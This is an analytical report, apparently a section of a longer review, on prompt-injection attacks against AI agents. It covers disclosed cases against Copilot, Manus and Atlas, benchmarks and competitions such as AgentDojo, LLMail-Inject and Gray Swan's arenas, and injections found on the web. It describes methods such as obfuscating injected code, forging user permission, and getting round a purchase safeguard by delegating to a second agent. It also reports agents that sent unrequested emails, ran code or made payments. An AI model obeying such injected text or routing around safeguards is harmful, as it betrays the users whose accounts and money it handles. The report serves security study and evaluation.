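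Rehberger put his instructions in a source-code file because this was easiest to test, though a web page or bug report could also have carried them. The developer had to work on the file with Copilot in the chat window. Copilot then changed the setting and ran a command that opened the calculator on the developer's computer as a harmless proof. The same access would have let an attacker install malicious software, which Rehberger also demonstrated by connecting a computer to a remote control server.

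He also made a version with characters invisible to a developer reading the file. It worked several times, but he says such attacks are often very unreliable. Models commonly refused them, and VS Code usually showed a warning about the characters.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced the attack, told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August under CVE-2025-53773. He doesn't say in his post what the fix changed. He had recommended that a person approve each edit before Copilot saves it. He had also told Microsoft about other files an agent could edit to run code, such as the one that defines a project's automated tasks.

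In a November 2025 post collected on Intruder's page *CVE-2025-53773*, another researcher says he bypassed the fix. He says Microsoft then released a new fix, CVE-2025-64660.

### An email that ran code in Manus

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs, a security company's research team, attacked Manus, a general-purpose agent. The attack required Manus to be connected to a Gmail account and to process the attacker's email, but the user didn't have to approve any code.

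Manus flagged the hidden instruction in the first email as malicious and told the user. Salt Labs concluded that the agent had still been trying to follow the instruction, and stopped only because a safeguard detected that the action was dangerous. If so, the attacker only had to make the danger harder to detect.

The team tried several disguises, including base64, before succeeding with JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript programs with only a few different characters. Manus ran the program on a server and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs thinks Manus was trying to decode the text and display it, which would make this case slightly different from the others.

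The program was a basic JavaScript statement, and its output proved that an outsider's email could run code in the agent's environment. The demonstration didn't include stealing a file or an email, so the "potentially disastrous consequences" TechRadar describes depend on what else such a program could have reached. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it is no longer exploitable. TechRadar doesn't report what changed.

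Rehberger had already attacked Manus by another route in 2025. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, he describes a Manus tool that could open part of the agent's machine to the internet without anyone's approval. The machine ran a browser-based code editor, and the password was in a local file. An injection could therefore make Manus expose the editor with that tool, without the attacker having to disguise any code.

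### The automated attacker behind the resignation email

OpenAI trained a model to attack browser agents, and that model found the attack that made OpenAI's Atlas browser agent send a resignation letter. Before settling on an injection, the model could test drafts in a simulator that showed how the target would respond, including its full reasoning. It then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI doesn't disclose that reasoning to outsiders, so a criminal would have less information for improving an attack.

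The injected text was in the user's inbox, and the agent had a reason to read it because it had been asked to write an out-of-office reply. The attack used the agent's ability to write in the user's name to send the letter, so no secret had to leave the account. Since this was OpenAI's own test, the letter also served as proof that the attack worked.

OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, but doesn't say whether the agent asked in this test. If the agent skipped the confirmation, the attack bypassed that protection as well as misleading the model. If confirmations were switched off for the test, the demonstration shows that the model was misled, but not that a user would have lost their job.

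In response, OpenAI retrained the agent's model against the new attacks and released it to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it. Retraining addresses a different part of the attack than Microsoft's EchoLeak fix did. It makes the model less likely to follow the instructions in such an email, but the model can still send emails, as an email assistant must. OpenAI doesn't report how often the attack succeeded before or after the change.

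### What one success proves

A claim that a system can't be made to do something covers every possible input, so one counterexample refutes it. Before Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot, a customer could not truthfully say that strangers had no way to get data out of it. But a single successful attack doesn't refute a developer's claim that a system resists most attacks.

Nor does a success show how often the attack works. Suppose a researcher makes up to 300 attempts and publishes a video if one succeeds. A system that fails every time will certainly produce a video. If a system fails 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a video is:

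1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The video is almost equally likely in both cases, so it hardly helps a viewer tell them apart. Estimating a rate requires counting the failures too, as benchmarks and competitions do.

What a demonstration proves also depends on where its proof stops.

| Demonstration | What the proof shows | What remains to be established |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Data from Copilot's context could reach an outside server | How often employees' questions would retrieve the email |
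| GitHub Copilot | Text in a project could make Copilot run commands | How often developers would open a project with such text |
| Manus | An email could run code on the agent's server | Which private data that code could have reached |
| Resignation email | The agent could send a letter that the user never asked for | Whether a confirmation request would have stopped it |

A claim about many companies needs more evidence than one demonstration. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports the security firm Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to an attack through their AI agents. Tenet demonstrated that a fake bug report could hijack coding assistants and run an attacker's code on a developer's machine. This shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how many companies are vulnerable.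 Checking Tenet's figure would require knowing how many companies use the affected assistants, what permissions the assistants have, and whether an outsider could get a bug report to them.

Demonstrations don't show which products are safer either. A research team that spends six months on one browser and a day on another will probably find more flaws in the first. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity reported more than 20 issues in AI browsers and extensions from five companies. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers considered OpenAI's Atlas the best protected of the products they tested, even though their main demonstrations were attacks on it.

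### What a failure proves

Salt Labs' first email to Manus failed when Manus detected the attack and warned the user. If the team had stopped there and reported that result, the report would have been true but misleading.

Thousands of failed attacks are more informative than a few, but it matters what the attackers could do. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, trying false authority, fake emergencies and several languages, but the secret never leaked.

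The assistant had instructions not to reply to emails, so most attackers got no feedback and could not improve an attempt that had nearly worked. Its system prompt also named the secret file and prohibited revealing it. At first the assistant read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval fixed this by having it process each email in a fresh context window. By about the 500th email, the assistant had also written in its memory that the volume of emails suggested a coordinated security exercise.

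Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection after his experiment, though he suspects a smaller or less capable model would have done worse. The experiment is reasonable evidence that casual attackers without feedback rarely get a secret out of a strong model that has explicit instructions to protect it. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who can practise on a copy of the assistant, or about an ordinary mailbox where nobody has named the file to protect.

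In one of Zenity's experiments, researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in an Amazon account's shopping cart and add a delivery address, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did. The safeguards worked as designed on Atlas's own actions, but they didn't stop Atlas from asking a second agent to take the same action.

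### What a patch changes

A patch usually breaks one part of an attack. This is often the channel that carries data out, because ordinary software controls it and engineers can fix it without changing the model. The email program Superhuman had a flaw much like EchoLeak. Willison explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that Superhuman's assistant could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A request for an image could therefore submit the contents of the user's emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix.

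Closing the channel stops every injection that relies on it, whatever its wording. But Copilot's list of approved domains had dozens of entries, each of which may host services that forward or store data, and the researchers needed only one of those domains. An attacker can also choose a harmful action that doesn't send data anywhere.

When a report lists an attack as fixed, it may mean only that one particular injection has stopped working. Zenity hijacked ChatGPT through a user's connected Google Drive and had it search for secret keys and send them out through an invisible image. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the firm's summary of its results, lists the attack as fixed and explains in brackets that the injection the researchers used no longer works. A reworded injection might still work.

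Michael Bargury, one of Zenity's founders, distinguishes "soft" boundaries, which rely on the model's behaviour, from "hard" ones, which make an action technically impossible. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, he considers the soft ones imaginary. That view is too strong for a company facing careless attackers, since a model that refuses most injections will stop most of theirs. The article also reports that hard boundaries remove useful features, and Zenity says vendors frequently relax them under competitive pressure.

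### Disclosure, CVE numbers and bounties

Most researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. This took about five months for EchoLeak and about six weeks for GitHub Copilot. Developers need a way to receive such reports. When Rehberger reported his Manus finding in June 2025, he found only the ordinary support email address. By the time of Salt Labs' report, researchers could use Meta's bounty programme.

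A CVE number is a public identifier for a particular software flaw. The system works best for software that customers install in numbered versions, since they can check whether theirs is affected. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted service that Microsoft changes on its own servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the public record for EchoLeak, has only a dash in place of a version number. Customers had nothing to install and no old version on which to repeat the attack, so by the time of publication outsiders had to rely on Aim Labs and Microsoft for accounts of what had happened.

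The severity score that usually accompanies a CVE number follows a formula called CVSS. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists the ratings behind the Copilot flaw's 7.8. The formula adds a term for impact to a term for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. A successful attack had a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of which counts 0.56:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

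For exploitability, the ratings were local access (0.55), low complexity (0.77), no privileges needed (0.85) and user interaction required (0.62):

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83

The sum is 7.71, which the formula rounds up to 7.8. "Local" means that the code runs because someone opens the malicious content on their own machine, even if the attacker is far away. If Microsoft had classed the flaw as an attack over a network, which counts 0.85 instead of 0.55, the score would have been 8.8. Two people who agree on every fact of an attack can therefore give it noticeably different scores.

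The formula has no term for how often the model follows the injection. The closest is complexity, but it has only two values, low and high, so an injection that works one time in fifty can have the same score as one that works every time.

The score doesn't measure whether anyone is using the flaw either, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA assesses separately. On 13 August 2025, CISA noted in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record for the Copilot flaw, that there was no known exploitation, that the attack couldn't be automated, and that the technical impact was total.

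Bounties are an even poorer guide to severity. OpenAI paid $1,111 for Zenity's ChatGPT attack, in which an outsider who knew only a user's email address could take control of that user's current and future conversations. The payment is good evidence that OpenAI accepted the report, but its size depends on the company's payment rules and budget as well as the possible harm.

### Vulnerability or expected behaviour

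Developers can accept that a demonstration happened and still disagree about whether it revealed a vulnerability. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack by the security firm LayerX in which a web page gave the agent a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. The last step was to copy login credentials from the user's private code repository, though the credentials in this test were a harmless text file. All six browsers and plugins that LayerX tested complied, and none flagged the theft as a violation of its rules.

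According to LayerX, the companies responded differently to the same finding: OpenAI fixed the issue in Atlas, Anthropic tried to fix it but the patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies didn't reply. A company may close a report because it considers the behaviour expected, can't reproduce the attack, or already knows about it.

In such a case, the user opened the page, told the agent to play the game and had given it access to the repository, and the agent followed the steps. A developer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The attack can still count as a security failure, because the page's author gained access to a repository they had no right to open. The printing service in the confused-deputy example is insecure for the same reason, even though it prints exactly what its code tells it to.

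The dispute is easier to settle when an attack gets past a specific control. Rehberger's injection turned off the approvals meant to protect the developer, so Microsoft could hardly call that expected. If the agent had asked before running a command and the developer had clicked "yes", Microsoft could have argued that the control had worked and the developer had made a mistake. GitHub's own researcher Michael Stepankin found that even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model in his tests, could be reliably tricked, according to the technology news site The Stack. He concluded that people still need to monitor the model's actions and that approvals remain necessary for now.

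A flaw's severity can also depend on the user's settings, so a single published score may not fit every user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security firm Manifold got Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to read a user's Gmail and documents. Another browser extension forged a click that started one of Claude's built-in tasks. Manifold rated the flaw high-severity by default, but critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because they would see no sign of the attack.

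### Who publishes demonstrations

Aim Security, Salt Security, Zenity, LayerX, Tenet and Manifold all sell security products or services. This does not suggest that they invent results, and Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak by fixing it. But a company that sells protection gains from finding dramatic attacks, has little reason to publish weeks of failed attempts, and chooses how to describe what it finds. Ravia ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails, which he says can protect all AI agents, not just Copilot. The attack shows that Microsoft's safeguards had gaps, but it is no evidence that Aim's product has fewer, and Ravia reports no test of that product.

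Descriptions of the harm can also go beyond what was proved. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter* covers claims by the security startup Codewall about break-ins that didn't involve prompt injection. In one, Codewall said its agent had gained access to millions of chat messages at the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey confirmed the flaw but said a forensic investigation had found no unauthorised access to client data. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian considered the attack plausible but thought Codewall had blurred the difference between being able to reach data and taking it. The Manus demonstration similarly showed that an attacker could run code, but not that files were stolen.

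Developers have their own interests. OpenAI published the resignation email while announcing that it had retrained its agent, so the announcement also advertised the process that found the failure. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to examine its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack that used two web pages. The first contained a forged user request that gave the agent permission to share private information, and the second used that permission to have the agent send out the user's Gmail messages. Perplexity's security lead says in the post that the company closed the gaps. His statement helps confirm that the weaknesses were real, but it is only weak evidence that the fixes are thorough, because Perplexity was about to sell the product and Trail of Bits was working for Perplexity.

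An outsider can check a demonstration more easily if the researcher reports the product, model, date, settings, the user's exact request and the number of failed attempts. Running the same request without the injected text also helps. If the agent sends an email only when the injected text is present, the injection probably caused it. This comparison is hardly necessary when the injection makes the model output an odd word like "cow" or "duck", but it matters when the agent does something it might have done anyway.

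By these standards, the GitHub Copilot finding is the best supported of the four. Rehberger named the setting and the steps, showed the attack on video and described where it was unreliable. Microsoft reproduced the attack. Rehberger also says that Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported the same flaw and that Ari Marzuk apparently found it in parallel. EchoLeak has a detailed technical account and Microsoft's acknowledgement. The Manus report rests mainly on Salt Labs' description, and the resignation email case rests mainly on OpenAI's. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, but outsiders can't tell from its post whether the agent asked for confirmation before it resigned.

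## How often attacks succeed in benchmarks, competitions and developers' tests

Benchmarks, competitions and developers' tests can produce very different attack success rates for the same model. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model of late 2025, published rates include 0.5%, 1%, 4.7%, 35% and 63%. These can all be correct because the tests used different attackers, allowed different numbers of tries and counted different things.

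### How a benchmark produces a rate

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that researchers later used to test spotlighting, CaMeL and many other defences. Each test case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent will read during the user's task.

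Every user task is paired with every attacker's goal in the same setting. For office work, Slack, travel and banking, in that order, this gives:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

When the agent finishes, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. If researchers try several attacks on each case, they can count the case as a success for the attacker when any one of them works, which gives a higher rate than the average for a single attack.

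In AgentDojo's original tests, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a detector was added. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker ones often accepted the injected instruction but failed to carry it out, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also gives the model each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the model can't do the task even then, its failure to do it for an attacker is weak evidence that it is secure.

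The success rate also depends on the attacker's goals. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code, so the same agent would have a lower rate on a benchmark with more goals of that kind.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft challenge that collected attacks from people, whereas many benchmarks build their cases from a few attack templates. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant running on either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. To succeed, an attacker had to make the assistant send a message with exactly the specified text to a specified address. At the hardest level, the text had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

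Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps each of their emails had passed, but they couldn't see what the assistant wrote. The table tracks the emails from the first phase.

| Stage reached | Emails |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 |
| Address correct | 6,100 |
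| Text also correct | 3,000 |

Only 0.8% of submissions got through every stage. Another 21,400 emails produced exactly the required message, but detectors had flagged them. Counting them would raise the rate to 6.6%. Flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged ones, so wording that works on the model also tends to alert the detectors.

The success rate was only 0.8%, but teams could keep trying, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated what share of the teams attempting each level eventually solved it. At the hardest level on GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model used as a detector, and 17% beat all the defences together. The language model also took more work to beat. Averaged over all levels, successful teams needed 89 tries before they first beat the classifier and 506 before they first beat the language model.

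In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, and no email got past the full set on GPT-4o-mini. They had changed the detectors, the system prompt and the input cleaning at the same time, so it's unclear which change helped.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the challenge on newer models and counted any unauthorised tool call as a success. The rate was 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. On earlier agent benchmarks, GPT-5's rate had been at most 0.2%, which mainly showed that it resisted the templates in those benchmarks.

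### The public competitions

The largest count of attempts comes from a competition that the AI security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Participants induced every kind of misbehaviour tested at least once in every model.

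Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%. The paper divides by user sessions instead and reports an average of 12.7%, which is presumably higher because one session can contain several attempts. It reports 27.1% for indirect prompt injection and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Some of the direct attacks were jailbreaks, such as requests for malicious code, so the overall figure combines jailbreaking with prompt injection.

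Gray Swan followed this with the IPI Arena, a competition on indirect prompt injection alone. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave its user a final answer with no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

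Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. If the researchers had counted only submitted attempts, the success rate would have been 12.8%.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's answer also concealed the attack, which lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the concealment rule.

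Participants could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attacks over several turns.

Researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to measure how well attacks transfer from one model to another. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though there were only 44 such attacks. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The earlier competition had also found that attacks that succeed against robust models transfer best, and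 that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do better to practise on the most robust model available.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the IPI Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, as well as a public bug bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

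### Developers' own figures

Developers publish a model's safety results in a system card, usually when they release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of indirect prompt injection. In the first, the attacker is GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacking model. Its success rate fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI had also extended its training against GPT-Red for Astra, so the test used much the same kind of attacker that Astra had been trained against.

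The second test uses attacks collected in Gray Swan's arena, so it better checks whether the training generalised. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of cases on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had its safeguards switched on, so some of the protection may have come from software around the model. Other models in the same family may be less resistant. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, far above Astra's 0.21%.

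*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which also uses Gray Swan's attacks. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | In OpenAI's card | In Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
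| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different rate in each column because OpenAI and Anthropic used different editions of the benchmark. OpenAI's had 1,810 attacks, while TechFeed reports that Anthropic's had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore can't be compared directly, though each can be compared with the other figures in its column.

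Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Anthropic models in the tracker, including Claude Opus 5.5, did almost as well. The rate was 94.3% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading developers' progress hasn't reached every model that companies can buy or download.

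### Change since 2025

Few tests have lasted long enough to show a trend. Gray Swan built a benchmark called ART from 4,700 successful attacks in the 2025 competition. At the time, a single attack from ART worked for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attacks the success rate was close to 100% for most models. By 2026, Claude models almost never failed on ART, and TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced it for that reason. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

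*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, lists Claude Mythos Preview's attack success rate on ART as 0.1% after one attempt and close to zero after 100. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100 for Opus 4.5, probably on an earlier version of the benchmark. The difference may not all be improvement, because the two versions probably differ in more than the models tested. The notes also list about 18% for Opus 4.6, nearly four times the 4.7% reported for its predecessor.

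In Anthropic's browser test, adding safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks much more than using a newer model did. Without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. VentureBeat took these figures from a single table in the Opus 4.8 system card.

In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, the same attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. This difference probably overstates the improvement, because participants had written some of the attacks specifically to beat the older model and none to beat the newer one.

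### What repetition does to a rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A 1% chance per attempt therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The next table compares this formula's results with rates from system cards, as reported by The Decoder, Schneier on Security and, for Opus 4.6, VentureBeat. In the Opus 4.6 test, the agent worked through a graphical interface, without safeguards.

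| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates every time. The main reason is that some scenarios are harder for the attacker than others, and the single-attempt rate averages over all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only:

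½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

In the extreme case, every attack works in one scenario out of 100 and none works in the rest. The success rate is then 1% whether the attacker makes one attempt or a thousand. In general, if *p* varies between scenarios but stays fixed within each one, using the average in the formula overestimates the success rate.

The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can learn from failures. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance on each of the first 50 attempts, works out what nearly succeeded, and has a 5% chance on each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 95%, compared with 63% if the chance had stayed at 1% for all 100 attempts. Gray Swan's benchmarks don't capture this learning, since their attacks were written beforehand, many for other models. Defenders can learn too, for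 example by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails.

Attempts on different victims aren't independent either. If a criminal sends one text to a thousand people who use the same assistant, the text may fail on almost all of them or work on a large share. An average success rate of 1% across many different texts is consistent with both outcomes.

The kind of work an agent does can matter more than the number of attempts. Opus 4.6, which failed so often in the graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. A company that uses the model in a browser would learn very little from the coding result.

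### Whether a low rate is enough

When the attack success rate falls on an unchanged test, the newer system resists those attacks better, and an attacker who relies on them will need more attempts or more skill. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is real progress and hard to dismiss as training for the test. But a lower rate doesn't guarantee security, because the benchmark contains only attacks that someone has already found, and adaptive attacks have broken several defences that stopped nearly all attacks on fixed tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product, which also depends on how many injections the product encounters and what it is allowed to do.

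A low rate may still be good enough for ordinary use. Banks don't stop all card fraud, and email filters let some phishing through, but people use cards and email anyway because the benefits outweigh the losses. The same reasoning can apply to an assistant. Suppose it meets 1,000 injections a year, and 0.2% of them succeed at a cost of $500 each. The expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.002 × $500 = $1,000 a year

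A company that saves many hours of work with the assistant would reasonably accept that. It would be strange to reject the assistant for lacking a guarantee that the company's employees can't give either.

But the comparison with fraud has weak points. A bank can estimate next year's fraud from many years of recorded losses, while the 0.2% comes from attacks that researchers happened to collect. Nobody can recall a leaked file the way a bank can often reverse a payment. A cardholder may spot a false charge on a statement, whereas most of the IPI Arena's successful attacks left no trace in the agent's answer. An attack that works on one assistant may also work on every other assistant running on the same model, so the losses can occur all at once.

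Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks at scale. If a provider's agents meet 100,000 injections a day, a 0.2% success rate means 200 successful attacks, and Anthropic's 1% rate for Opus 4.5 would mean 1,000. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, that 1% came from an adaptive attacker combining known techniques. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about scale for agents that process thousands of outside inputs every day.

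Whether a rate is low enough therefore depends mostly on the worst damage a successful attack could do. If the assistant in the example could expose a customer database, and each breach cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $10 million a year instead of $1,000. To get back to $1,000 by improving the model alone, its developer would have to cut the success rate from 0.2% to 0.00002%, or one attack in five million. Even the 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 competition would be too few to confirm a rate that low. Removing the assistant's access to the database would eliminate that loss without the need to confirm such a low success rate.

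## The gap between demonstrations and criminal theft or fraud

Researchers have misled nearly every kind of AI agent, but the public record so far contains hardly any confirmed losses. It contains many injected texts, fewer serious attempts, and a handful of real agents that obeyed. A hidden order to send money shows what its author wanted, but not that any agent read it. An agent that obeys may still cause no loss if other software blocks the action.

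### Injected text on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to assess what each suspicious text was for and whether it belonged on the page. People then checked the results.

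Most of the real injections were not criminal. Some site owners were playing pranks, and others wanted AI summaries to add context or recommend their business over its competitors. Several told AI agents to stay away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

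The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search left out email and most social media, and it may have missed unusually worded injections, which a skilled attacker would be the most likely to use. Google sells products that these injections target, and its post promotes its own defences, but it had little commercial reason to report that most of the attacks were crude.

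The security firm Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a page with a PayPal link and full instructions for paying a fixed $5,000. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani took this detail as a sign that the text was meant for immediate use, not as a test. He may be right, but the article doesn't report that any agent paid.

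Forcepoint searched for attacks and sells protection against them, so its ten examples don't show how common such attacks are. It found the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. But according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Some injections could make money without an AI agent that can make payments. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on instructions hidden for AI agents in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). Many were meant to get an AI reviewer to approve an advertisement, or to push a phishing page up the search results, according to a summary by the Japanese news site @IT, *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？* (2026). The criminal would then defraud people in the usual way.

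### Attempts to steal money

In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One used a fake documentation site for a Python library, built to rank highly in searches so that a coding agent looking for help with the library might find it. In text outside the visible part of the page, the attackers told the agent that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and gave it a card payment link. The page also had code to send a similar amount in cryptocurrency and then display a fake key.

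This is clearly attempted fraud, and Zscaler found ten linked projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it found no agent that had paid outside Zscaler's own tests. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than $3, and Zscaler suggests that the criminal may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The fraudulent site also showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a $3 payment would not prove that an agent had made it.

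Zscaler then built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results measure what Zscaler's own agent did, though the company calls them evidence of "measurable real-world impact". Zscaler sells a product that detects these pages.

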